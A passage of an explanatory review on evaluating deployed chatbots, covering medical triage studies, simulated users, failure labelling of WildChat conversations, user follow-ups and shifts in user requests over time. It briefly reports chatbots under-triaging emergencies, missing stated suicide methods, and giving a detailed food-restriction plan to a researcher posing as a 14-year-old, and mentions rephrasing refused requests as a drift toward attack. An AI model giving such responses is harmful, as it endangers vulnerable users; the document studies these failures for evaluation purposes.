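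The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o may have been responding to that detail, in which case its mistake was failing to ask the first participant about it.

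Even when a chatbot suggested the right condition, people often didn't use it. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, roughly twice as often as in people's final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. People barely improved on that rate when choosing among them, since 38.7% of the conditions they named were correct. Two participants seem to have judged the advice by how human the chatbot appeared, and one said it "seemed pretty confident".

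The simulated patients reproduced part of this problem. They named conditions correctly much less often than the chatbots did alone, a drop about half as large as the one with people. But they did not reveal the problem with choosing a level of care, where they did as well as the chatbots alone and people did much worse.

The simulated patients also varied far less than people. The researchers ran ten for each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot. In 26 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from the last nine.

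The simulation also did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, people did only about two or three points better, and the margins of error were about as large as the effect. How well simulated patients named conditions in a scenario had no relationship to how well people did.

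Bean and colleagues conclude that developers need to test medical chatbots with people before release. Their results support this, although they tried only one simple simulator. A simulator that forgot symptoms or ignored advice as often as people do might have predicted the results with people better. The participants were also simulating in a sense, because they were paid £2.25 to read about symptoms they didn't have. Someone with a real headache doesn't need a script to know that it came on suddenly, but may be too frightened to describe it clearly.

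The three models are now old, and the researchers expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, but they say it is unclear whether this will help people who use them. Several later studies cover newer systems but had no participants, so they can't settle the question. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patients' messages reconstructed from medical conversations. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with instructions for the task. So at least one cause of the failures in the trial probably remains.

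This cause is important because doctors learn much of what they need by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctors' diagnosis after reading the referral letter and talking with the patient matched their final diagnosis. When a test supplies a complete description of the case, the chatbot doesn't have to ask for this information.

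### Posing as someone at risk

Researchers can also write the messages and pose as users who would be hard to recruit safely. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and researchers varied the details to produce 960 responses. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In some borderline cases, its advice changed when the case included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

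Some of the cases described suicidal thoughts. The service sometimes displayed a crisis message, but it did so more often when the patient mentioned no specific method than when the patient named one. Nobody could ethically recruit suicidal people to make this comparison. The finding matters even if real patients would have used different words, because a system that misses a clear statement of danger has a fault no matter who typed it.

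The 52% figure is harder to apply to patients because it depends on which emergencies the clinicians chose and how they described them. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave five simulated emergencies to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both recognised all five. This result doesn't contradict the 52% figure, because Brown tested different systems on far fewer cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format affects how many failures researchers find.

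The same reasoning applies to a researcher who poses as a teenager. Suppose she tells a chatbot that she is 14, asks how to eat as little as possible without her parents noticing, and receives a detailed plan. She has shown that the chatbot will give such a plan to someone who says she is 14. If she sends the same messages but gives her age as 30, she can also see whether the chatbot takes age into account.

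But she hasn't shown how often this happens to teenagers. A real 14-year-old might never mention her age, or might spend weeks talking about school before she mentions food. If the researcher keeps rephrasing a request the chatbot has refused, she is also moving from ordinary use towards an attack. And she can't tell from the conversation whether a teenager would follow the plan, laugh at it or show it to a friend.

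Replacing the researcher with a language model allows more and longer conversations, but may make the user less believable. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that simulated patients tend to be polite, orderly and medically coherent, without the changing emotions of real patients. This is a particular problem when testing how a chatbot responds to distress, because it might respond well to a clear paragraph about hopelessness but badly to three angry words.

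### Checking a simulator for one purpose

How realistic a simulator must be depends on what the developer wants to conclude from it. Suppose a charity uses simulated tenants to look for faults in its housing chatbot, and the chatbot gives one of them the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice. The charity can confirm the mistake by checking the law and repeating the question, so it hardly matters that the simulated tenant was more polite than a real one. But if a thousand simulated tenants all get the right deadline, the charity can't assume that real tenants will too, because they may not tell the chatbot the date on the notice.

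If the charity wants to choose between two versions of the chatbot, it needs to know whether the version that does better with simulated users also does better with tenants. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full comparison with simulators and then giving people a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every area the chatbot covers. The charity should also decide beforehand what counts as success. For instance, it could ask tenants after the conversation when they have to reply and what they plan to send.

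Suppose half of the tenants using each version get this right. With 100 tenants per version, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Testing 100 per version is therefore a useful check if the simulator puts one version 30 points ahead. Confirming a five-point difference would take nearly 800 tenants per version, and a charity that could recruit that many would have little need for simulated ones.

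Estimating how many tenants will get the wrong deadline requires more evidence than choosing the better version. The simulator could rank the two versions correctly and still greatly underestimate how often both fail, so the charity would have to compare simulated failure rates with real ones, preferably for each type of problem. An average can hide errors that offset each other, such as overestimating failures for repairs and underestimating them for evictions.

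Zhou and colleagues also recommend testing a simulator on conversations from different people than those used to improve it. If the charity adjusts its simulated tenants until they match the first 100 real ones, it needs other real tenants to find out whether the adjustment worked. Trying several simulators can show whether a result depends on a particular model, but they may all be too patient in the same way.

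## Can a failure be recognised from the conversation alone?

Comparing simulated failures with real ones requires someone to decide which real conversations failed. Researchers who work with records think a good grader can usually tell by reading the text. Replay depends on this assumption because it uses an automated grader to judge every reply, and Potts and Sudhof propose monitoring live conversations in a similar way. Researchers who work with users object that the text often omits what the person wanted and almost always omits what happened afterwards.

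Users and graders can each identify failures that the other would miss. A grader may catch a wrong answer that the user believed and so didn't report, but can't tell from reading a well-written letter that it arrived too late.

### Reading 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof had an AI model label a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after removing the adversarial and unclassifiable ones. It found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign of noticing. In 12%, the user reacted, for example by complaining, correcting the chatbot or repeating the request. In the other 9%, the user caught one problem and missed another.

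A company that searched only for complaints and corrections would therefore miss most of these failures. Potts and Sudhof say it would catch 12%, but it should also notice the mixed cases, which would bring the total to 21%.

The two researchers first read 100 conversations each and settled on eight types of failure. They found thorough checking by hand impractical because the conversations could require anything from understanding complex code to detailed knowledge of pop culture. Instead, they supervised Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the models labelled 1,000 conversations, compared their answers and refined the instructions.

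When the models labelled conversations directly, they disagreed too often. Potts and Sudhof then split the work into two stages. In the first, three models looked for 63 specific signals, such as the user correcting the chatbot or the chatbot contradicting itself. In the second, the annotator received a short report of these signals, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and, if so, what type. For the bromide conversation, the report might have listed that the chatbot didn't ask a clarifying question and that the user stopped replying.

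The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops before the chatbot has solved the user's problem. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question. In a "confidence trap", it states something false and the user accepts it. Each of these three was more common than all the visible failures combined. In four rarer types, the chatbot loses track of the request, repeats an answer that has already failed, contradicts itself without admitting it, or only partly recovers from a mistake. The annotator assigned only 10 conversations to the eighth type, unexplained failures.

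Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, probably because a programmer can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

### How far to trust the labels

The two-stage method made the models agree much more often. Potts and Sudhof measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.84 for judging whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible, and from 0.16 to 0.81 for identifying walkaways.

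But in the second stage both models read the same report, so they may have agreed because they shared the same information, even if it was wrong. The models agreed less about the signals in the report. Kappa was 0.49 for factual errors, 0.55 for whether the chatbot had missed the user's intent, and 0.21 for whether it had answered without asking for needed clarification. All of these figures compare models with each other, not with the people who had the conversations.

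Walkaways, where the user stops replying without a word, are especially doubtful as signs of failure, because someone who gets a good recipe and goes to cook it does the same. The annotator was instructed to check whether the last reply had met the user's need, but had to guess what that need was.

The share of invisible failures also partly reflects how people used WildChat. Users can show a reaction in the text only by writing again, and most of these conversations contained only one user message, so almost any failure in them would count as invisible. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%, which is a better guide to how often people overlook or ignore a failure when they have a chance to react.

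Potts and Sudhof also checked whether newer models still fail in these ways. They had four models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write new replies to 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though the judge was again Opus 4.6, which was grading some of its own replies. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this means little because no user saw the new replies, so nobody could have complained about them. "Walkaway" remained one of the three most common labels even though nobody could have walked away, so the label evidently doesn't require a user who gave up.

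The original rate of 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the full sample's rate of 63%. If 41.7% of all single-message conversations failed, about 98% of the longer ones must have failed. The overall rate may therefore depend heavily on details of the labelling.

Both researchers are affiliated with a company, Bigspin AI, and they recommend their list of failure types to product developers. They have published their data and code, so others can check the labels. Their study is good evidence that users often let errors pass without comment, but the 63% figure is a rough estimate of the share of conversations in which the AI failed the user.

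### Asking the people who had the conversations

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach, asking 26 college students to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and report conversations that seemed worth reflecting on, good or bad. The students used a browser extension to submit a link to each conversation, its purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. This produced 194 usable conversations from 25 students.

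Two researchers read the student's purpose and note first, then the conversation. They counted a failure only when the note or rating indicated that the student hadn't achieved the goal. By this rule, 45 of the 194 conversations failed. Their average rating was 3.02, compared with 4.54 for the others.

Some difference was inevitable, since a low rating was one way to identify a failure. It's more surprising that the failed conversations scored as high as they did. Only 6.2% of all the conversations received a 1 or a 2, so a company that investigated only those would have found at most 12 of the 45 failures.

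Ojewale and colleagues say most of the failures make sense only when the conversation is read alongside the user's note. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave a rating of 4, and wrote that the answers were helpful but that the chatbot "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". The researchers saw nothing in the conversation that marked it as a failure. Another student noted that the chatbot had given section numbers from an older edition of a book. In 11 of the 45 cases, the student was dissatisfied but the researchers couldn't identify why, even with the note.

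These examples show that notes can add information, but the study doesn't show how often the notes are needed. The researchers always read the notes first, and nobody judged the same conversations without them. A grader who looked up the citations might have caught the errors in the first example. The second example would have been harder, because the grader would also have needed to know which edition the student was using.

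The text contained some clues to whether a conversation had failed. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with only one message. But a developer who treated every follow-up as a sign of failure would be wrong about 70% of the conversations that had one, since people also write again when a conversation is going well.

Users' reports also have a serious gap, because people can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Students reported factual errors in only seven conversations, which Ojewale and colleagues treat as a minimum for this reason.

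### Why 63% and 23% can't be compared

The studies counted different things, so their two rates don't show that the AI annotator exaggerated or that the students overlooked most of their failures. Potts and Sudhof included failures that users didn't notice, while Ojewale and colleagues excluded them by definition. If Potts and Sudhof had counted only failures that drew a reaction from the user, their rate would have been 13%, which is lower than the students' rate.

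Even that comparison would be unfair. A student could mention a problem on the form without raising it in the conversation, but WildChat's users had no form. The students also chose which conversations to submit and may have preferred unusually good or bad ones. They used ChatGPT later than WildChat's users did, for different purposes and with different models.

### What a grader needs to know

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements of chatbot replies with the users' own ratings. Ninety users had asked chatbots in Chinese for help with recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills, and had rated the replies. The test covered 6,474 of these replies. When models knew nothing about a user's past ratings, their judgements correlated poorly with the user's, at between 0.13 and 0.21. Giving a model the user's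 profile and a summary of their ratings in other tasks raised the correlation to 0.36, which is still weak.

Human readers may find this difficult too. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read the same pair of conversations and judged which system would satisfy the user more, or whether the two were about the same. They agreed only 47.4% of the time.

However, a grader can misjudge a user's satisfaction and still recognise a failure, since satisfied users may be wrong about what they have received. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used a successor to τ-bench, in which a program again checks whether the chatbot has completed each errand. Three people read 150 conversations with simulated customers and rated how satisfying each one was. Of the conversations they considered satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate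 for the whole set, so their ratings were not useful for judging whether the task had succeeded.

An AI grader that saw the customer's goal and a record of the chatbot's actions did much better than one without this information. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 32.7% for the other grader and 40.2% of all the conversations in that part of the study. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a grader's access to evidence matters more than its ability. This seems likely, because a message saying "I've changed your flight" reads the same whether or not the chatbot changed it. However, the two graders also had different instructions, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence.

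These results suggest a compromise for products with a clear outcome, where the company can check its own records. An airline, for example, can look up whether a booking exists without asking the customer. The company behind a general chatbot usually has no such record. It can see that someone asked how to get a deposit back, but not whether the landlord paid.

### One conversation, three verdicts

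Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write a letter requesting her £900 deposit back from her former landlord. The chatbot writes a polite letter with no mistakes about the law. She thanks it and leaves. A grader who reads the conversation marks it as a success, because she asked for a letter and received a good one.

The next day, the company asks her to rate the conversation. She gives it 3 out of 5 and explains that the letter sounded like a solicitor, so she rewrote half of it. By her account, the conversation was a partial success. The grader couldn't have known this, because the user did the rewriting in another program.

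The landlord ignores the letter. After a month, she looks for other help and finds a free service that settles deposit disputes, but it only accepts cases within three months of moving out. She missed the deadline two weeks ago. She still had time to use the service when she first wrote to the chatbot, but it never asked when she had moved out or mentioned the deadline. She might have avoided this failure if it had asked.

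All three verdicts are defensible. The grader judged the letter, the woman judged how much work it saved her, and the last verdict reflects what she lost. Even the outcome doesn't show whether the reply was to blame. If the landlord had refused to pay because he was bankrupt, she would have lost the money whatever the chatbot wrote.

A grader told to check for deadlines could have found this failure from the text. But the company first has to learn that deadlines cause problems, and it might not learn that from conversations that all look successful. Following up with one user can reveal the problem and so improve the grading of many later conversations.

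### Field tests and follow-up questions

In a field test, people use a system in fairly realistic conditions while researchers observe. Schwartz and colleagues recommend several sessions over days or weeks, so researchers can see how people adapt. Participants report their experiences and what they did next, and researchers compare these reports with the logs.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that included field testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications. Field testers used chatbots to plan a meal, plan a trip or learn about a television series without spoilers. They supplied their own details, such as what they couldn't eat, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. They then answered a questionnaire about whether the information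 was accurate and complete, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

Annotators also read the conversations. The table shows the example scores that NIST (2025) published for one chatbot in each scenario, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Scenario | Annotators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Planning a meal | 3.56 | 2.03 |
| Learning about a series | 3.58 | 5.00 |

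Users saw less risk than the annotators in two scenarios and more in the third. The two groups answered different questions, so the size of each gap means little. In the third scenario, users reported no spoilers but rated the answers only halfway up the scale for helpfulness and completeness. A test for spoilers alone would have missed this weakness.

Before NIST calibrated their judgments, the annotators also could not tell from the text in 111 of 741 cases whether a chatbot had broken the rules of its scenario.

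The questionnaire didn't measure the final outcome either. Researchers asked participants how likely they were to cook the meal, but not whether the meal made anyone ill. A longer test could include that question the next day, but would cost more. Researchers have to recruit participants, protect them from harm, build somewhere for them to use the system and wait for results. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many people regard such work as slow and expensive. Such tests are also too small to find very rare failures.

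Participants may also behave differently in a test. An early NIST plan describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions". Someone planning an imaginary trip has less reason to check the visa rules than someone who has paid for flights.

Follow-up questions avoid this problem because they concern something the user really wanted to do. A few weeks later, the company could ask a random sample of users whether they got their deposit back. This costs less than a field test, but the company needs permission to contact people, and a message about an old conversation could reveal a private matter to someone who shares the user's phone.

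Many people also won't answer when a company asks about their conversations, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 conversations failed. If half of the people with failures reply but only a tenth of the others do, the company will receive 140 replies, 50 of them describing failures. The failure rate will appear to be about 36% instead of 10%. Reminders and small payments might reduce this distortion, but they won't help with people who never discover the mistake, such as a student whose teacher doesn't notice a false citation.

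### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test both claims on the same conversations. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding an option that automatically collects a random fraction of users' conversations, alongside those that people choose to submit. With users' permission, researchers could collect 1,000 conversations this way and ask each user what the conversation was for, along with a rating and a note. A month later, the researchers would ask the users what had happened. Experts would check the facts in the AI's replies.

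A panel with all of this information would decide which conversations had failed the user. Separate graders, people and AI models, would judge the same conversations with less information. Some would see only the text, some would also see the user's purpose, and some would see the text, purpose, rating and note. None would know the panel's decisions.

If the graders with only the text found nearly all of the panel's failures and raised few false alarms, companies could rely on the text alone for conversations of that kind. If knowing the user's purpose made a large difference, a chatbot could ask for it at the end of some conversations. If graders still missed many failures after reading the purpose, rating and note, companies would need to follow up with users or obtain records of the outcome.

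With a failure rate of about 25%, the experiment would include 250 failures, enough to estimate to within about six percentage points what share of them each group of graders found. The researchers should also report results separately for different kinds of request, because a grader may be able to spot broken code but not an unsuitable travel plan. Estimates for each kind would be less precise, and serious but rare harms would need a separate study.

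Asking users about their goals might also make them write clearer requests next time. To check for this, the researchers could wait until the final follow-up to question a random half of the users, and see whether that half's conversations fail more often.

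## Do findings hold when the users change?

Even if graders identify every failure correctly, the failure rate they calculate is based on the people who used the system during the test. Suppose a housing charity tests its chatbot with tenants and finds that it gives the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice in 2% of conversations. A year later, the chatbot may have different users, or the same users may have different requests, and the charity needs to know whether the 2% still applies.

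### Four kinds of change

Different people may start using the chatbot. If the charity advertises at language schools, more of its users will be people who are still learning English. The overall failure rate will then change, even if the chatbot serves each kind of tenant exactly as well as before.

Existing users can also change their behaviour. Tenants who used to describe their problem in a sentence might start pasting in long emails from their landlords. The old result would then describe requests they no longer make.

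Tenants' standards can rise too. Those who called a letter acceptable last year may reject an identical letter this year because they have since seen better ones. This makes old and new ratings hard to compare, but it doesn't affect a count of wrong deadlines, since a deadline is right or wrong whatever the tenant thinks of it.

Finally, a new model can change what people ask. If the charity's next chatbot can read photographs, tenants will send it pictures of their eviction notices. The old test contained no pictures, so it can't show how often the new chatbot misreads a date in a photo.

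New people, new habits and new features can all cause prompt shift, which is a change in the mix of requests a system receives.

### Reweighting an old result

A developer can sometimes correct an old result for a change in the mix of users without running any new tests. If group 1 accounts for a share w₁ of conversations and has a failure rate of r₁, and so on for each of n groups, the overall prevalence P is:

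P = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose fluent English speakers account for 80% of the charity's conversations and get a wrong deadline in 1% of them. People learning English account for the other 20% and get a wrong deadline in 6%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If each group later accounts for half of the conversations, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%, even though the chatbot is no worse for either group. An engineer who blamed the latest update for this 75% increase would be looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

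Each group's share has to be measured in conversations rather than users, because a few heavy users can account for many conversations. The groups also have to differ in ways that affect the failure. If the charity had recorded only its users' ages, it couldn't have corrected for their English.

Reweighting doesn't work for a group that nobody tested. Suppose lodgers, who often have fewer legal rights than tenants, start using the chatbot and account for 10% of conversations. The original two groups keep their four-to-one ratio and contribute 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate. Lodgers could add between zero and 10 points, putting the overall rate anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. The charity can narrow that range only by testing the chatbot with lodgers.

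The calculation also doesn't work if the failure rates within groups have changed. Suppose people learning English begin writing to the chatbot in their first languages, and their failure rate rises from 6% to 9%. At equal shares the true overall rate would be 5%, but the charity would still calculate 3.5% from its old figures.

If the rates within groups stay the same, the overall rate can't grow by a larger factor than the fastest-growing group's share does. In the first example, the share of people learning English grew by a factor of 2.5, from 20% to 50%, and the overall rate grew by a factor of 1.75. This limit doesn't help with a new group such as the lodgers, because their share started at zero.

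### Requests from other times, groups and places

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a method they call LENS to study how much requests differ between users and whether the differences affect a model's performance. They took the first message and reply from English conversations in WildChat and sorted them by time, user group and place. They defined the user groups by when people started using WildChat and how many requests they sent per day. The nine places included California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

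They then trained small models on conversations from different groups of users. For example, one model was trained on conversations with people in Tokyo and another on conversations with people in California. Both answered new requests from California, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. Across 192 such pairings, each repeated with three types of model, the model trained on the same group that made the requests won an average of 73% of the comparisons.

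GPT-4o recorded only which answer was better, so a model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison. The 73% figure therefore doesn't measure how much quality fell, though the paper's abstract presents it as a large drop in performance.

The average also hides a large difference between time and the other two categories. The table shows how the mismatched models did. The last column shows how similar the two sets of requests were, where 1 means the same. Random samples of WildChat requests scored 0.96.

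| What differed | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

Models trained on older conversations performed only slightly worse than the models they were compared with, although the gap tended to grow as the conversations got older. Models trained on a different group or place from the one they were tested on almost never performed best.

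That is surprisingly one-sided for two models that differed only in which WildChat conversations they learned from. It also doesn't match the similarity scores, since requests from different user groups were more alike than requests from different times. One likely reason is that the two models in each time comparison learned from overlapping months, while those in the other comparisons learned from separate groups or places.

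Another possible reason is that people repeat themselves. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often reuse a template, so a model trained on their requests may already have learned from requests very similar to those in the test. A few prolific people may also account for some of the regional differences. Both published examples from Massachusetts are requests for a "vividly detailed" story, and both from Pennsylvania are requests for a script about college sport. The only published example from Paris is in French, although the researchers tried to keep only English conversations.

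The models were much smaller than those behind the main public chatbots, and each learned from only 5,000 or 10,000 conversations. A company that trains a small chatbot on one hospital's patients should take the results as a warning before offering it to another hospital. The results are weaker evidence about a large general model, which has learned from a far wider range of text. They also concern training on the wrong users, so they don't show whether testing a finished model on the wrong users is a smaller or larger problem.

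### New people or new habits

Requests can change over time because people develop new habits or because new people arrive. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, separated these explanations by following about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most were probably new. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day to see how overall use changed.

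The daily samples changed a lot. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. By the end, users also sent about 1.5 times as many messages per conversation.

But individual users changed very little. For example, the complexity of their messages, which the researchers measured by sentence length, rose by 6% to 10%, compared with about three times that across all users. Most of the overall change came from people who joined later and used Copilot differently from the start.

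This matters for anyone who tests with a permanent panel of users. If Copilot's developers had recruited a panel in April and kept using it, they would have seen steady habits and missed most of the change in how people used Copilot. The panel's requests would also have become less varied. Users were asking for roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task, and covering fewer subjects, by the last quarter of their time in the study.

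Differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Frequent users did more programming and professional writing and planned fewer trips. They also seemed to complete more of their tasks. When they asked for a summary, for instance, their completion rate was 19 percentage points higher.

The completion rates are doubtful, however. GPT-4o-mini decided whether each task was complete. When the two researchers checked 300 WildChat conversations themselves, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. The label also partly reflected whether the user had a definite task, since GPT-4o-mini often marked a conversation that consisted of "Hi" as incomplete. The study's evidence that these groups ask for different things is therefore stronger than its evidence that Copilot fails one group more often.

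It also shows more clearly whom a test based on WildChat represents. WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's most frequent users. Even among WildChat's occasional users, 14.5% of conversations are about programming and 0.6% are about travel, compared with 5.1% and 3.2% among Copilot's occasional users. A test based on WildChat would therefore contain few questions like Caldass's.

A few sources can also suddenly change the mix of conversations. In WildChat-4.8M, the larger release, 39% of conversations begin with a long block of text that appears in at least 100 conversations. The most common block, which tells the model to play an AI named Zexy in a gaming group, begins 200,698 of them. Most of these conversations arrived in bursts, so a failure rate from a month with a burst would partly measure how well a model handles one repeated prompt. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided the worst of these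 bursts by using only conversations from before September 2024.

Their main finding covers six months of one product and concerns averages. If half the users moved towards longer conversations and half towards shorter ones, the average would stay the same and the study would miss both changes.

### Rising standards

People can become harder to please even if their habits stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for this in 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. On this public website, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and can choose one, call it a tie, or vote that both are bad. All the votes analysed were on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

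For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, which is fast given that the share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Votes on which answer was better were much more stable. In 2024, people who preferred one answer chose the stronger model's about two thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. An old ranking of two models may therefore remain useful after an old acceptability score is out of date.

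New voters alone don't explain the rise. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

Harder questions could also produce more "both are bad" votes. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language of the request, whether it involved code or maths, and several labels for difficulty, the monthly rise fell only slightly, to 1.63 points. For easy English requests with a single reply, it was 1.30 points. The public data didn't include the text of the requests, though the researchers could identify those that recurred very often, which should change least. The estimated rise for these was 1.61 points, but it was too uncertain to rule out no rise.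 People probably became pickier, though harder questions may account for some of the rise.

"Pickier" could mean that people demand more from an answer, or that they look more closely and notice mistakes they used to miss. If they are noticing more mistakes, complaints could rise while the number of failures stays the same. We can't separate these explanations using the votes. Chen and colleagues suggest showing people answers with known flaws to see whether they are catching more of them.

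Rising standards can also hide progress. An average model on Chatbot Arena in August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 20.6%, compared with 19.4% at the start, so a company that tracked only this share would have concluded that nothing had improved.

Developers can correct for this by keeping some old models in the test. If "both are bad" votes on other unchanged pairs have risen by three points since January, the developer subtracts three points from the current figure for the model being studied. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 fixed models, 17 of which appeared to be getting worse, and the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They recommend reporting the uncorrected figure as well, because people's needs may have grown, and a product that no longer meets them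 has a problem even if it hasn't changed.

### How much changed requests affected OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's replay method has a new model answer requests that users sent to the previous model, so it depends on those requests still being typical after the release. Williams and colleagues checked how much this mattered for GPT-5.4 by splitting their forecasting errors into two parts.

For the forecast, the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.2's users, with GPT-5.4 writing the answers. After GPT-5.4's release, they did the same with conversations from its own users, in the same simulated setting. Any difference between the two replays came from the conversations. The researchers then compared the second replay with GPT-5.4's real answers. Both used conversations from the same period, so any difference came from faults in the simulation.

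Suppose a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies in the first replay, 20 times in the second and 60 times in real use. The changed conversations account for a factor of two and the simulation for a factor of three, so the forecast is too low by a factor of six. The two errors can also cancel out. If the rate were 5 in the second replay and 10 in real use, the forecast would be right by luck.

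Faults in the simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI considers this good news because it expects improving the simulation to be easier than predicting what people will ask. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected.

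A 2.5-fold error can still be serious. A company that expected 40 dangerous replies a day and got 100 would probably wish it had waited. The analysis can't show why the conversations changed. GPT-5.4's users may have been different people, or the same people asking for different things. The earlier replies in their conversations also came from a different model.

The researchers also found that old conversations can become less representative even while the same model is in use. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions then, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations available, although they used a longer period themselves.

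Their result covers successive models in one series, and they warn against applying it to a model that can suddenly do something new. OpenAI lists other reasons past conversations could be a poor guide, including major product changes, world events and the time of year. For example, a replay of August's conversations might contain far fewer homework questions than the model would receive in October.

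### Whether the results conflict

LENS seems to show that a change of users is a large problem for a model, while OpenAI's analysis suggests that it is a fairly small one. The results differ partly because LENS compared the quality of two models' answers, while OpenAI measured how often one model misbehaved. A model could lose 88% of its comparisons because its answers were a little less helpful, yet invent facts no more often than its rival.

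They also studied different changes. The most one-sided LENS results came from comparing separate groups or places, whereas OpenAI compared users of the same product a few months apart. The LENS comparisons over time are closer to OpenAI's, and their results were much milder. Training a small model on last season's requests is still a different test from having a large model answer them, but both suggest that a few months' change in one service's requests does limited damage.

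Requests to Copilot changed a lot in six months, yet changed requests had little effect on OpenAI's forecasts. The formula for prevalence helps explain this, because a large change in what people ask can affect some failures much more than others. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of factual lookups and 2% of all other tasks. When lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot's tasks, the overall failure rate would have risen only from about 1.4% to 1.5%. The effect would have been much larger for a failure that happened only when people asked for writing or editing, because the share of those requests nearly doubled.

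Users' rising standards would not have shown up in OpenAI's analysis, because Williams and colleagues used the same automated grader with the same instructions before and after the release. This makes their rates easier to compare over time, but the rates could stay the same while users became less satisfied.

The results don't show what happens when a product reaches a group it has never served. If a company opens its chatbot to schoolchildren, the finding that its adult users this month resemble last month's is of little help. None of these studies measured how often a current large model fails each group of users, and reweighting requires those rates.

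### Keeping a test up to date

A developer who expects the mix of users to change should recruit testers by group. Suppose the charity can check 1,000 conversations. If it follows the original mix, only 200 will come from people learning English, so it will know their failure rate only roughly. When the two groups later have equal shares, its reweighted estimate of 3.5% will have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Checking 500 conversations from each group instead would reduce the margin to about 1.1 points. The charity could still calculate the original 2% by weighting each group by its original share.

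Each round of testing should also include new users, since the Copilot study suggests that they bring most of the change. Returning testers can still show whether people's habits or standards have changed.

The charity should keep a fixed set of requests and another that it refreshes from recent use. If it used only the fixed set, it would keep testing for problems that tenants used to have. If it used only recent requests, it couldn't tell whether a worse result came from the new chatbot or from harder questions. It should also save some old answers so that people can judge them again. The table shows what each comparison can reveal.

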